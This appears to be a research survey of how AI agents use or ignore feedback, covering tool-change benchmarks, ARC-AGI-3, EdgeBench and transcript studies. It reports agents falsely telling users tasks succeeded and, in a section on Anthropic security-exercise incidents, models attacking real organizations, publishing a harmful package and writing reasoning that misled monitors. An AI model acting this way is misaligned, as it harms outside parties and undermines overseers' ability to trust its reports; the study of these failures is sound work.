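In ScrambleToolBench, an agent can usually tell that a tool has changed because it returns the wrong kind of result. *Experience Rot* (Xu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) studies changes after which the tool still returns an ordinary success message. In one example, an agent schedules a meeting and lists the participants under `attendees`, as the calendar requires. The field's name then changes to `guests`. For the next meeting, the agent writes `attendees` again, even though the tool definition it sees now lists `guests`. The calendar accepts the request, ignores the unknown field and stores a meeting with no participants.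 The agent tells the user that the meeting is scheduled.

The researchers gave six models a calendar, a task list and a mail program, and compared three groups of runs on the same final tasks. In one group, the agent had no experience with the tool. In another, it had just completed a similar task with the current version. In the third, it had completed that task with a different version, so its experience was outdated. An earlier attempt counted only if it succeeded, so the outdated method had worked when the agent used it.

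The table shows success rates in percent. With incomplete documentation, the agent can learn, for example, that a priority is a number from 1 to 4, but not whether 1 or 4 is the highest.

| Where the correct usage appears | No experience | Valid experience | Outdated experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere in the documentation or definition | 63 | 100 | 23 |
| Documentation only, for fields and values | 100 | 100 | 26 |
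| Documentation only, for what a number means | 88 | 100 | 42 |
| Tool definition | 100 | 100 | 49 |

When the documentation is incomplete, repeating an earlier method is reasonable. An agent without experience has to guess the usual convention. It was always right when January was month 1, but only 40% of the time when January was month 0. An agent with experience doesn't need to guess, and nothing in the documentation reveals that its experience is outdated. The 23% success rate is therefore due to the hidden change, not to the agent ignoring evidence.

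The last row is better evidence of a problem. The new field name was in the tool definition, and agents without experience used it correctly almost every time. Agents with outdated experience still used the old field or value in 69% of their first attempts. In one run, the GLM-5.3-Flash agent noticed that a field was missing from the new definition, but reasoned that the tool had accepted it before.

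Experience also made agents less likely to search the documentation. When only the documentation listed the fields, agents without experience always searched it before acting, but agents with experience did so in at most 6% of runs, whether or not their experience was current. With complete documentation, success fell as agents did more outdated tasks, from 46% after one to 33% after three and 26% after ten.

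### Checking what actually happened

With complete documentation, agents with outdated experience failed 348 times, and in 347 of those runs they told the user that the task was done. They had some basis for this because the service had accepted their requests, but an accepted request doesn't prove that the calendar contains the right people. To check this, the agent has to read the stored meeting after writing it.

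In the runs where the tool definition showed the change, agents used the old method and then checked the result 97 times, and they succeeded in 94 of those runs. Without a check, they succeeded in 1 of 184. Qwen3.8-Flash always checked its work and solved all of these tasks, even though it first used the old method 88% of the time. MiniMax-M3 never checked its work, and it solved 5% of them.

These differences are between runs in which agents chose to check and runs in which they didn't, so Xu and colleagues also told agents to check. The table shows success rates with outdated experience and the average number of calls to the language model per task.

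| Change to the final task | Complete documentation | Calls | Incomplete documentation | Calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 4.0 | 23% | 4.8 |
| Instruction to read the documentation | 99% | 3.7 | 25% | 5.1 |
| Instruction to check the result | 91% | 6.5 | 69% | 10.6 |

Agents with valid experience needed 2.9 or 3.1 calls, so checking more than doubled or tripled the number of calls, partly because the agents had mistakes to correct. The researchers didn't measure how many extra calls checking takes when nothing has changed, which is presumably the more common situation. That number should be lower, since the agent can stop after one successful check.

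Reading the documentation uses fewer resources and works slightly better when it contains the answer, but the instruction to read it has to be in the user's final message. Putting the instruction in the system prompt, which applies to the whole conversation, lowered success to 29%. Agents then followed it 98% of the time in the earlier task but only 4% of the time in the final one, apparently because they treated it as already completed.

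A service can also return the stored object after every write, so that the agent sees the result without requesting it. This raised success from 45% to 79%. In 59 of the 77 remaining failures, the agent received an object with the wrong contents and did not try again to fix it.

### When the old tools openly fail

The failures in Experience Rot might depend on the misleading success messages. *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026) tests changes that produce a plain failure message instead. It adapts the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which people sort cards by a rule that changes without warning. In Ye's version, the agent has three groups of scheduling tools that are all described as doing the same job, but only one group works at a time. The working group sometimes changes during the session, while the descriptions stay the same.

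The table shows the percentage of turns in which agents completed the task after the second possible change. At that point, either the same group kept working, the first group started working again, or a group worked for the first time.

| Model | Same group | Earlier group | New group |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98 | 100 | 87 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 94 | 75 | 66 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 100 | 99 | 60 |
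| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 80 | 74 | 39 |

Tools that fail openly don't prevent the problem, especially for the weaker models, which often settled into a routine that left out the group of tools that worked. But an agent could complete every task by trying all three groups in every turn, as with the four boxes when submissions carried no penalty. GPT-5.5 called all three in about half of its turns after a switch to a new group.

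Ye therefore also measured set-shifting accuracy, the product of the shares of calls that went to the working group after each change. If half the calls go to the working group after each of two changes, accuracy is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, even if every task succeeds. GPT-5.5 averaged only 0.14. With a prompt instruction to reuse the last tool that worked and switch after a failure, its accuracy rose to 0.86. The same instruction raised DeepSeek's accuracy from 0.38 to 0.74 but hardly helped MiMo or Gemini. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek could evidently follow the feedback, but didn't by default.

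### How often real tools change

Many agents connect to their tools through a common standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). In *MCPEvol-Bench*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied the histories of 515 MCP servers, programs that each offer a set of tools. By the latest versions, developers had modified 32.5% of the original tools and removed another 22.1%.

An agent may get no warning of such a change. *SchemaCaps* (2026) found that a common software kit for building agents silently accepts changes to a tool definition during a session unless a developer turns on a check. Calls to a service may not reveal a change either. Xu and colleagues cite an earlier test in which four of five real services ignored an unknown parameter without returning an error.

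Liu and colleagues also used a language model to update 123 servers in realistic ways, such as adding tools or rewriting descriptions. Twelve models then attempted 201 tasks on the original and updated servers, and another model scored their work from 1 to 10. After five rounds of updates, GPT-5.4's average fell from 7.23 to 6.24 and Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 7.22 to 6.18. Claude Opus 4.6's average fell much less, from 7.15 to 6.77. Planning and reasoning errors rose by about 35%, but agents made few additional errors in formatting their tool calls.

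These drops are weak evidence that agents stick to old habits. The agents saw the updated definitions from the start and hadn't used the original tools earlier in the run. The researchers had also kept only tasks that agents could do well with the original servers, so some decline was likely after any change.

In one example, an agent did worse because it followed the new text. The task was to find morning trains from Beijing to Shanghai, and the original tool accepted city names. The updated description mentioned that another tool could look up station codes. The agent responded by looking up the codes, but it searched between only two stations and missed the other trains, so its score fell from 10 to 5.

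### Old habits from training and from the conversation

PIPE tests commands that a model learned in training, while Experience Rot and the set-shifting test concern methods that worked earlier in the same session. ScrambleToolBench involves both. Its meaningless names keep the model from using what it learned in training, and reassignment makes its recent discoveries wrong. An agent that fails to learn a name like `fn_efc8` isn't necessarily being misled by an old habit, because the name suggests no particular use.

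Both kinds of memory can lead an agent to repeat an old call when the current definition gives a new one, but recovery from that mistake seems to differ. Fine-tuned agents in PIPE often repeated an old name after an explicit correction, while agents in Experience Rot nearly always recovered once they chose to check the result. But agents that received the stored object without asking for it often left it wrong, so those that choose to check may simply be more careful. The models also differ, since PIPE's fine-tuned agents are mostly small and from older generations.

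The remedies differ more clearly, because starting a new conversation removes recent experience but not what the agent learned in training. Saved notes can bring the recent experience back, though. In tests by Xu and colleagues, outdated notes in a memory file lowered success by 27 points compared with current notes. The survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) reports that few memory systems check whether a saved method still matches the tool's current version.

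Researchers could test whether the two kinds of memory fail alike by fine-tuning one copy of a model on the old version of a tool and letting another copy use that version once in conversation. Both copies would then use the new version, which would respond to old calls sometimes with an error message and sometimes with a false success message. If both copies made the same first mistake equally often but only the fine-tuned one repeated it after an error message, then habits from training would be harder to correct than what a model learned in conversation.

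## Tasks built so that memory cannot help

A tool with a scrambled name still does a familiar job, such as reading a file. Some benchmarks go further and make the rules new, so that an agent can learn them only by acting. These benchmarks hide the rules, generate new worlds, leave the goal unstated, or score how much an agent improves over time.

### Rules the agent has to discover

Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *OdysseyArena*, built four small worlds with hidden rules:

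- **Turn On Lights:** the agent has to switch on every light in a network, but the switches affect each other.
- **AI Trading:** the agent trades shares whose prices depend on hidden factors, with daily news as a hint.
- **Energy Dispatch:** the agent supplies a power grid while wind and solar output follow hidden cycles.
- **Repo System:** the agent installs software packages until a project runs, without a list of which versions conflict.

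Suppose light B responds to its switch only while light A is on. An agent that presses B's switch while A is off sees no change and may conclude that the switch does nothing. It has to turn on A and try B again to find the rule. Remembering this rule won't help with the next task, where the lights are connected differently.

The table shows average results over four attempts at each of 30 tasks per world. AI Trading results are profits, and the others are success rates, all in percent.

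| | Turn On Lights | AI Trading | Energy Dispatch | Repo System |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 81.7 | 92.6 | 25.0 | 77.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 44.2 | 67.7 | 30.0 | 65.8 |
| GPT-5 | 28.3 | 17.3 | 23.3 | 62.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 18.3 | 8.6 | 0.0 | 48.3 |

These models date from 2025, so the scores are out of date, but the study's control is still useful. The strongest models solved nearly every task in Turn On Lights when the researchers gave them the rules. The gap between 44.2% and a near-perfect score therefore comes mostly from having to learn the rules through feedback.

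Xu and colleagues also measured a loop ratio, which tracks how much an agent repeats invalid actions after negative feedback. Models with higher loop ratios succeeded less often, and those with the highest ratios couldn't solve the tasks. This doesn't show that loops cause failure, because a weak model may both repeat itself and fail for other reasons, and failed runs usually last longer, which leaves more time for loops. Repeating an action can also be sensible, as with light B or a tool that fails at random.

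In 47 failed runs by Gemini 3 Pro, the researchers found repeated invalid actions in 13, too little exploration in 38, forgotten evidence in 27 and poor planning in only 2. Some runs had several of these problems. The scaffold may have contributed to the forgetting, because it kept the history of actions and results but dropped the model's earlier reasoning.

### Generated puzzles and famous games

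*AgentEscapeBench* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) generates escape rooms from 32 kinds of tool, such as tools that decode text or search a graph. A program works backwards from the exit to build a chain of tools and items, then runs the chain forwards to compute the answer. A language model adds a story with clues. Using a tool correctly can reveal more tools and items, and the agent wins by submitting the answer.

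The table shows success rates in percent by the number of tools and items in the puzzle. There are 60 puzzles of each size except the largest, which has 30.

| Size | People | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 98.3 | 90.0 | 96.7 | 91.7 |
| 10 | 95.0 | 83.3 | 83.3 | 83.3 |
| 15 | 85.0 | 80.0 | 70.0 | 83.3 |
| 20 | 81.7 | 71.0 | 53.3 | 60.0 |
| 25 | 80.0 | 60.0 | 43.3 | 13.3 |

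Longer puzzles offer more chances to make a mistake, so some decline is inevitable. If Opus had the same chance of failing at every part, its 90% on the smallest puzzles would imply 0.9⁵, or 59%, on puzzles five times as large, close to the 60% it scored. The same calculation predicts 85% for GPT-5.4 and 65% for Gemini, far above their actual scores. Those two seem to have been more likely to fail at each part when the puzzle was longer, perhaps because they lost track of earlier results.

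The benchmark also measures feedback use more directly. When a tool call fails, the agent learns which parameters were right and which were wrong. Guo and colleagues count how many attempts an agent needs to call a tool correctly when it can work out the parameters from the opening clues.

Suppose a tool has three parameters with four plausible values each, which makes 64 combinations. An agent that guesses, keeps the correct values and replaces the wrong ones needs about 3.4 attempts on average, compared with 32.5 for an agent that notices only whether the whole call worked. In the smallest puzzles, efficient models needed fewer than two attempts, while GPT-5 needed nearly five. In puzzles of size 20, the average number of attempts ranged from 2.42 to 6.52.

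An agent that reads the clues well, though, gets the call right the first time and never needs the error feedback, so the count reflects both how well the agent reads clues and how well it corrects mistakes. A better measure of correction would count only the attempts after a first mistake and check whether the agent kept the correct values.

Researchers can look for recall by comparing how agents do in generated worlds and in famous ones. Cui, Yuan and colleagues did this in *TALES* (2025), a collection of text games that includes synthetic games and classic adventures such as Zork, for which players have published walkthroughs. The best agents scored below 15% on the games written for people to enjoy and much better on the synthetic ones, so they evidently couldn't turn whatever they remembered into a complete solution. But the classics are also longer and harder, so the comparison can't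 show how much recall helped. Measuring that would require new games of similar length and difficulty.

*BuilderBench* (Ghugare, Ji and colleagues, 2025), in which agents build structures from blocks, is based on the argument that some sets of skills are too large to memorize. The tasks also have to differ in the skills they require. Ten different blocks can form over 3.6 million towers, even before counting other shapes, but one routine for placing a block on top of another builds them all.

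### Games without instructions

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) checks for this kind of overlap directly. The benchmark is a set of 135 small games, and its designers considered two games probably too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined.

Each game appears as a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colors. The player can use some combination of five keys, an undo button and clicks on cells. Nothing in the game explains the controls or the goal. The games contain no words, numbers, familiar symbols or conventions such as green for "go". A player needs only basic ideas, such as that objects persist and can collide. The first level is easy enough for the player to learn how the game works, and later levels combine what the player has learned.

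Ten members of the public tried each candidate game, and the foundation kept it only if at least two of them finished every level. Its statement that humans can solve 100% of the games refers to this standard, not to a typical person's score. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

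The score depends on how many actions the agent needs:

level score = (human actions / agent actions)²

The human figure is roughly the median among people who finished the level, and a cap limits the credit for beating it. If the human figure is 10 actions, an agent that needs 20 gets 25% and one that needs 100 would get 1%, but official runs stop at five times the human median. Later levels count for more.

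Of the 135 games in ARC-AGI-3, 25 are public, 55 are for testing commercial models and 55 are for a competition. The foundation released a program that scores 100% on all the public games by replaying human moves. Like the Brute in Atari games, it needs no feedback. The other 110 games have to stay hidden because an agent needs feedback only if it doesn't already know the game.

### From under 1% to 100% in eight months

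At launch in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. In July, Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2%, according to ARC Prize's *Results* page. By November, several models had scored above 97%.

Scores depend heavily on what the scaffold lets the agent remember. In the standard scaffold, the model keeps only the notes it writes. The alternative uses the provider's memory features, which preserve the model's private reasoning between moves and condense long histories. The table gives percentage scores on the hidden games. The GPT-6 Astra scores come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the other standard-scaffold scores come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, a news report on the foundation's December results.

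| Model | Standard scaffold | Provider's memory |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7 | 99.9 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8 | 97.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2 | 97.7 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3 | 100.0 |

With the provider's memory and maximum reasoning effort, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. This is a strong result because the baseline excludes people who failed the level.

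The gap between the columns is also evidence against simple recall. An agent that had memorized the games could replay the moves and would need to keep track of little more than its place in the sequence. GPT-6 Astra lost 37 points when it couldn't keep its reasoning, so it was probably using what it had worked out earlier in the game.

Astra's notes support this. In one game, it recorded the lengths of colored mechanisms and planned a sequence of changes to them. In a more elaborate scaffold that let it run code, it wrote programs to navigate a maze and predict the movements of patrols, and a script to check those predictions against what happened.

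The importance of memory also means that some early low scores were weak evidence about learning. OpenAI found that the scaffold used in July discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every move and eventually deleted the oldest moves. Changing both settings raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, while using about a sixth as much output. The Decoder reported that François Chollet, who designed the benchmark, accepts such settings if they are available to every user and weren't made for ARC-AGI-3.

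### Scores that rise with experience

*EdgeBench* (ByteDance Seed, 2026) measures improvement over at least 12 hours. Its 134 tasks include research problems, large software projects, formal proofs and office work, and took experts an average of 57 hours each. Agents can test their work locally at any time, and can also submit it to a hidden judge that returns scores or comments. The system also scores snapshots at regular intervals without showing the agent the results, so the researchers can see progress between submissions.

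Averaged over all the tasks, each model's best score so far followed this curve closely:

S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid / t)^β)

t is the time spent on the task, S_max is the highest score the agent approaches, t_mid is the time it takes to reach half of S_max, and β controls how sharply the score rises. A curve fitted to the first 6.5 hours predicted scores for the rest of the 12 hours to within about one point.

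The curve can separate a strong start from later improvement. Consider two invented agents, both with β = 1:

| Agent | S_max | t_mid | After 1 hour | After 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 0.5 hours | 40 | 58 |
| B | 80 | 4 hours | 16 | 60 |

Their final scores are almost the same, but A gained 18 points after the first hour and B gained 44. A may have had much of the solution in memory at the start, while B found most of it during the run.

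But a rising curve doesn't prove that an agent is learning, because the best score so far can never fall and extra attempts alone can raise it. Suppose an agent learns nothing and submits one random solution an hour, with every score from 0 to 100 equally likely. Its expected best score after t hours is 100t/(t + 1), which is 50 after one hour and about 92 after 12. This is the EdgeBench formula with S_max = 100, t_mid = 1 and β = 1.

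A fair control gives an agent the same total time, split into independent runs with nothing carried over between them. ByteDance Seed made this comparison and found that agents did better with continuous experience. This is better evidence of learning than the shape of the curve. But it doesn't separate the effect of the judge's feedback from the benefit of building on earlier work. Separating them would require a continuous run without the judge's replies.

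The researchers also estimate that agents' learning speed has doubled about every three months since September 2025. Because the curve uses elapsed time, a model that works faster or knows more at the start could appear to learn faster.

### How an agent can succeed without learning the rules

General knowledge still helps in a new world. An agent doesn't have to learn how decoding works in an escape room, or what an import error means in Repo System. One model can therefore score higher than another without making better use of feedback. Giving both models the rules, as in Turn On Lights, helps show whether they differ in learning the rules or in solving the task with them.

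Exhaustive search can also look like learning. An early contest with ARC-AGI-3 games ranked agents by levels completed and counted actions only to break ties. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) notes that an agent could take up to 96,000 steps per game. The winning program scored 12.58% by learning which actions would change the picture and trying as many as it could. Such a program uses feedback mainly to avoid wasting moves. Under the current formula, an agent that needed 96,000 actions where a person needs 100 would score about 0.0001%.

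Low scores can have causes other than poor learning. ByteDance Seed left out tasks that depend mainly on vision because failures on them would be hard to interpret. In ARC-AGI-3, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% on a variant of one game without a specially designed scaffold and 97.1% with it, so the model could perceive that game well enough. It still scored 0% on another game with the same scaffold, and the cause there is less clear.

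Published worlds also become training data. The ARC Prize Foundation believes this happened to its two earlier benchmarks, which use static grid puzzles written as numbers. While solving one of these puzzles, Gemini 3 correctly matched the numbers to the benchmark's colors, although the prompt had mentioned neither the colors nor the benchmark. A developer can also generate millions of similar puzzles and train a model on them without seeing the hidden test puzzles.

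ARC Prize has claimed that its hidden games "can't be memorized". That is reasonable for the solutions, apart from a small risk of leaks that the foundation acknowledges, but a model can still practice the format. Some of the rise from 0.5% to 100% may come from this practice, and outsiders can't check because they don't know what the companies trained on.

Practice can also teach an agent a good way to investigate. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent that tests guesses about a game's rules with short batches of actions and records in files which guesses were confirmed or rejected. It scored 75.56 on the competition's public leaderboard without training on the test games. Its method was prepared in advance, but the agent still had to find each game's rules by playing.

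### Do these scores predict ordinary work?

In *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize asserts that its games make the same demands on agents as real-world tasks. This is plausible for exploring and for revising a plan. But each game has a definite end and responds immediately and predictably, whereas colleagues and customers often respond late, vaguely or inconsistently.

The available comparisons don't settle whether ARC-AGI-3 measures feedback use separately from general ability. Nineteen entries on ARC Prize's results page have scores on both ARC-AGI-3 and ARC-AGI-2, one of the static puzzle sets. The rank correlation between the two is about 0.89, although ARC-AGI-2 involves no exploration, so ARC-AGI-3 rankings may mostly reflect general ability. Some entries are exceptions. GPT-5.6, for example, scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 but only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, though the scaffold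 probably explains part of that gap.

However, neither test consists of ordinary work. R&D World reports that GPT-6 Astra came third on a broader index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, five points behind Claude Fable 5.1, despite its near-perfect score on the games. One model's ranking can't show whether scores on the games and the index are correlated.

EdgeBench's tasks are much closer to ordinary work than ARC-AGI-3's games. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 scored 0.2% and 0.4% on ARC-AGI-3, yet their average scores on EdgeBench kept rising for hours, so a near-zero score on the games didn't mean that a model would stop improving on long practical tasks. EdgeBench ran both models in Codex, OpenAI's own coding scaffold, which condenses long histories. It is not yet known whether a near-perfect score on the games predicts faster improvement on such tasks, because EdgeBench's published curves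 predate the models that mastered the games.

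## What transcripts and incidents show

Researchers can also study the trajectories of ordinary runs, without renaming tools or hiding observations. Trajectories that include the agent's written reasoning are often called transcripts. They can come from real work as well as benchmarks, and large developers have hundreds of millions of them. But each transcript contains only one version of every observation, so researchers can't tell from it what the agent would have done if it had seen something else.

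### Scoring wasted moves

In *Exploration and Exploitation Errors Are Measurable for Language Model Agents*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) score an agent's moves without reading its reasoning. Their agents walk around a grid looking for subtasks, some of which they can complete only after others. At each cell, the agent learns which directions are open and whether the cell contains a subtask. The subtasks have random four-character names, so general knowledge doesn't help the agent guess their order.

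Exploring means visiting new cells. Exploiting means going back to complete a subtask that the agent has already found and is now ready for. Which of these is useful depends on what the agent knows:

| Situation | Useful targets | Type of error if the agent wastes a move |
|---|---|---|
| No subtask is ready | New cells | Exploration |
| The final goal is ready | The goal | Exploitation |
| Another subtask is ready, no new cells remain | That subtask | Exploitation |
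| Another subtask is ready, new cells remain | Either | Both |

A move counts as wasted if it doesn't reach a target or get closer to at least one. When there are several targets, this rule is too lenient, because an agent that paces back and forth between two of them gets closer to one with every step. Park and colleagues therefore add a stale score:

S = c + e + n

The terms c, e and n cover only the moves since the agent last entered a new cell or completed a subtask. The term c is the number of separate loops the agent has walked, e counts each crossing of the same connection between cells after the second, and n counts each visit to the same cell after the second. With several targets, a move that raises S is an error even if it brings the agent closer to one of them.

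Suppose an agent is in the middle of a three-cell corridor that it has already searched, with new cells beyond both ends. It steps right, back to the middle, left, and back to the middle. The first three steps don't raise S, since some backtracking is reasonable. The fourth brings the agent to the middle for the third time, so S rises to 1 and the agent has made an exploration error. If it steps right again, it crosses the connection between the middle and right cells for the third time, and S rises to 2.

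Across 13 models, exploration errors (on a logarithmic scale) accounted for about 95% of the variation in success rates, and exploitation errors for less than 1%. The exploration result follows partly from the design, because an agent has to find the subtasks before its steps run out. Exploitation may still matter, because an agent can neglect a subtask only after finding it.

An agent's moves alone don't show whether an exploitation error came from ignoring an earlier observation or losing track of it. To test this, Park and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 a running summary of what it had already seen, with no new information. Its success rate rose from 63.0% to 92.6% and both kinds of error fell, so losing track was probably a large part of the problem.

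Counting repetition as waste also makes sense only when the results are predictable. Karim and Keon (2026), in *Explore or Confirm?*, gave five models a limited number of noisy measurements in a simulated laboratory, where repeating a test can be wise. Three models still repeated tests too often, using most of their measurements on re-testing. A list of untried candidates reduced the repetition, which suggests that these models had run short of new things to try.

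### Solving the task and failing the quiz

Another approach is to let an agent finish its work and then ask what it learned. *What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) does this with T2QBench, a set of 30 generated text-game worlds with 224 tasks and 1,967 questions, such as where the cola is, which key fits a lock, or whether a box is locked. If the agent never had the chance to learn the answer, perhaps because it didn't open a chest, the correct response is that the question can't be answered.

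GLM-4.6 solved 100% of the tasks in small worlds, 85% in medium ones and 43% in large ones. Its quiz scores were much steadier, at 58%, 50% and 51%. The next table shows results for four models across all worlds.

| Model | Tasks solved (%) | Quiz answers correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 69 | 50 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64 | 54 |
| GLM-4.6 | 61 | 52 |
| Qwen3-32B | 34 | 59 |

Qwen solved the fewest tasks yet did best on the quiz. The scoring may explain part of this. An agent that sees less of a world has more questions whose correct response is "can't be answered", so the correct answers differed between models, and a model that readily gave that response would have had an advantage.

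For the same reason, I doubt the researchers' conclusion that too little exploration is the main problem. They point to the four models' low scores, 28% to 44%, on questions about hidden properties. But an agent that never tried to open a box could still answer correctly by saying it didn't know whether the box was locked. Its wrong answers must have come from guessing, forgetting or misreading.

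A wrong quiz answer also doesn't show that the agent ignored an observation during the task. GLM-4.6 solved every task in the small worlds, so it either didn't need the facts it later got wrong or had forgotten them by the quiz. The quiz does show that an agent can solve every task and still have a poor understanding of the environment.

### Do errors cause failure?

In *The Cost of Failure*, Wang, An and colleagues (2026) first measured how much of the text in natural runs of Qwen3-8B in ALFWorld consisted of failed actions and the resulting messages. The success rate was 40.1% in runs with no such text, 11.7% to 16.7% in runs with some, and 6.7% when it made up at least 40% of the total. This correlation alone does not show that the errors derailed the agent.

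Harder tasks lead to both more errors and more failures, so they would produce this pattern even if the messages did no harm. Failed runs also tend to last longer, as in OdysseyArena, so they leave more time for errors.

To separate these explanations, the researchers copied unfinished runs and continued the copies of each run from the same point, with the same game state and number of actions left. In some copies, they inserted failed actions and their error messages into the history. In others, they inserted neutral turns of the same length or deleted the most recent failures. The table shows the change in success rate, in percentage points, compared with continuing from the original history.

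| Change to the history | A quarter of the way through | Halfway through |
|---|---|---|
| 1 error added | −4.7 | −4.3 |
| 1 neutral turn added | −0.9 | −2.3 |
| 2 errors added | −5.7 | −6.0 |
| 2 neutral turns added | −3.8 | −3.0 |
| 3 errors added | −8.2 | −8.8 |
| 3 neutral turns added | −5.6 | −5.9 |
| 1 error deleted | +2.5 | +2.0 |
| 2 errors deleted | +20.0 | +13.6 |

Errors lowered success by 1.9 to 3.8 points more than neutral text did. With three added turns, about two thirds of the drop in success came from the longer history alone.

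The natural runs differed by 33 points, far more than any of the insertions produced. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because a natural run can contain many more than three errors, and natural errors also use up turns. Still, treating the 33 points as the effect of error messages would probably overstate that effect a great deal.

The deletions are harder to interpret because deleting an error also shortens the history, and only runs with at least two errors could have two deleted. The jump from about 2 points to as much as 20 therefore doesn't show that a second error is many times worse than the first. Still, an agent that learned from its failed actions should have done worse without a record of them. These agents did better, so keeping the errors in the history apparently hurt them more than it helped.

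Wang and colleagues also trained models with an extra reward for actions that ran without errors. Accuracy rose in all six combinations of model and task, and it rose most where error text fell most. The training evidently helped, but this pattern is another correlation. It doesn't show that fewer errors caused the gains, because an agent that gets better at a task will usually make fewer errors.

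### Mistaking the real internet for a simulation

In July 2026, Anthropic discovered that some of its models had broken into the systems of real organizations during security exercises. The model's task in each exercise was to find a piece of information hidden on a fictional target's computers. The model was told in its prompt that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected.

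The first report, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), largely took the models' written reasoning at face value. According to the report, the models attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the exercise, and the newest of the three models stopped once it recognized that its target was real.

In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed. By then it had found a fourth incident and examined the first three more closely.

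In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package on a public site. Its reasoning mostly described the internet as an elaborate simulation. When outside systems installed the package, the model took them for scripted parts of the exercise.

To check how ambiguous the evidence was, Anthropic showed each tool result by itself to fresh copies of the model, which judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly described what it saw as real in only 1% of its steps. Anthropic made the same comparison for an unreleased research model that had spent a long time testing whether its internet was real before wrongly deciding that it was a replica. Fresh copies judged 66% of the results from that period to be signs of a real system, while the model had clearly described what it saw as real in 31% of its steps.

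These gaps may also have causes other than bias. The copies answered a direct question, whereas Mythos 5 didn't address the issue in 27% of its steps. The copies also saw the results without the earlier context, including the statement that there was no internet access. That statement gave Mythos 5 some reason to interpret ambiguous results as simulated, especially since security exercises often contain realistic details. That reason should have weakened as contrary evidence accumulated, but Mythos 5 never ran a systematic test.

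Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It recognized that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise included it, because the company's name was nearly identical to the fictional target's.

### Replaying the incidents

Anthropic restarted the runs from chosen points with edited evidence to learn what might have changed the models' behavior. Chen and Chen similarly edited what ALFWorld agents saw.

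| Model | Added evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Stronger signs that the internet was real | No clear change in its actions |
| Mythos 5 | A plain statement that the system was real | Never published the package by the original route, but looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of replays |
| Opus 4.7 | A record of a long-established business | Acted against the target in 67% of replays, compared with 69% without the record |
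| Opus 4.7 | A notice on the target that access was not permitted | Acted against it in 23%, mostly just by reading data |
| Opus 4.7 | A message from the operator prohibiting access | Never acted against it |

Opus 4.7 responded to evidence about permission but not to evidence that the company was real, which makes sense because it already knew the company was real. Mythos 5's replays are more worrying because its actions hardly changed even when its words suggested it was using the feedback. At one point, stronger signs of a real system raised how often it wrote that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about 45% of the time either way.

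Written reasoning can therefore mislead a reader, like the false reports of success that agents gave after a tool had changed. It can also mislead monitoring software. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, and about 50% when it couldn't.

The replays also showed that the research model stopped much less reliably than the original transcript suggested. When Anthropic restarted that run from the point where the model had recognized a real company, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays, though it might have stopped later in others.

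### What seven runs can establish

The four incidents comprise seven runs, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. They show that capable models can discount strong evidence for a long time and do real harm as a result. No benchmark had revealed this. Anthropic acknowledges that it had never tested models on a security exercise that gave mixed signs of being real or simulated and had no intended solution within its scope.

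Such cases are rare, so the number of transcripts searched matters. The first review covered about 141,000 runs and missed the fourth incident. A later search of about 481 million transcripts found all four and nothing else as severe. Dividing seven by 481 million doesn't give a meaningful failure rate, because many of those transcripts had nothing to do with security. A useful rate would also have to count the runs in which a model reached the internet, saw similar evidence and stopped before doing harm, and a search for incidents leaves those out.

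Comparing models requires giving them the same situation. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. But the two newer models did so only after stating, correctly this time, that their surroundings were fake. Replays of the real transcripts partly avoid this problem because they start with genuine evidence. However, they also start with the harmful steps the original model had taken, and in the longer replays another Claude model had to invent the tool results.

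## How to design and report a test of feedback use

Unlike a search through transcripts, a test of feedback use can run the same task several times and change what the agent sees. Take a web server that fails to start, with a log showing that another program occupies its port. Four runs cover the main explanations for a success:

- **Normal:** the agent receives every observation.
- **No feedback:** the environment returns nothing informative.
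- **Changed observation:** one decisive fact is different. For example, the disk is full and the port is free.
- **Scripted baseline:** a simple program applies a fixed repair without reading the log.

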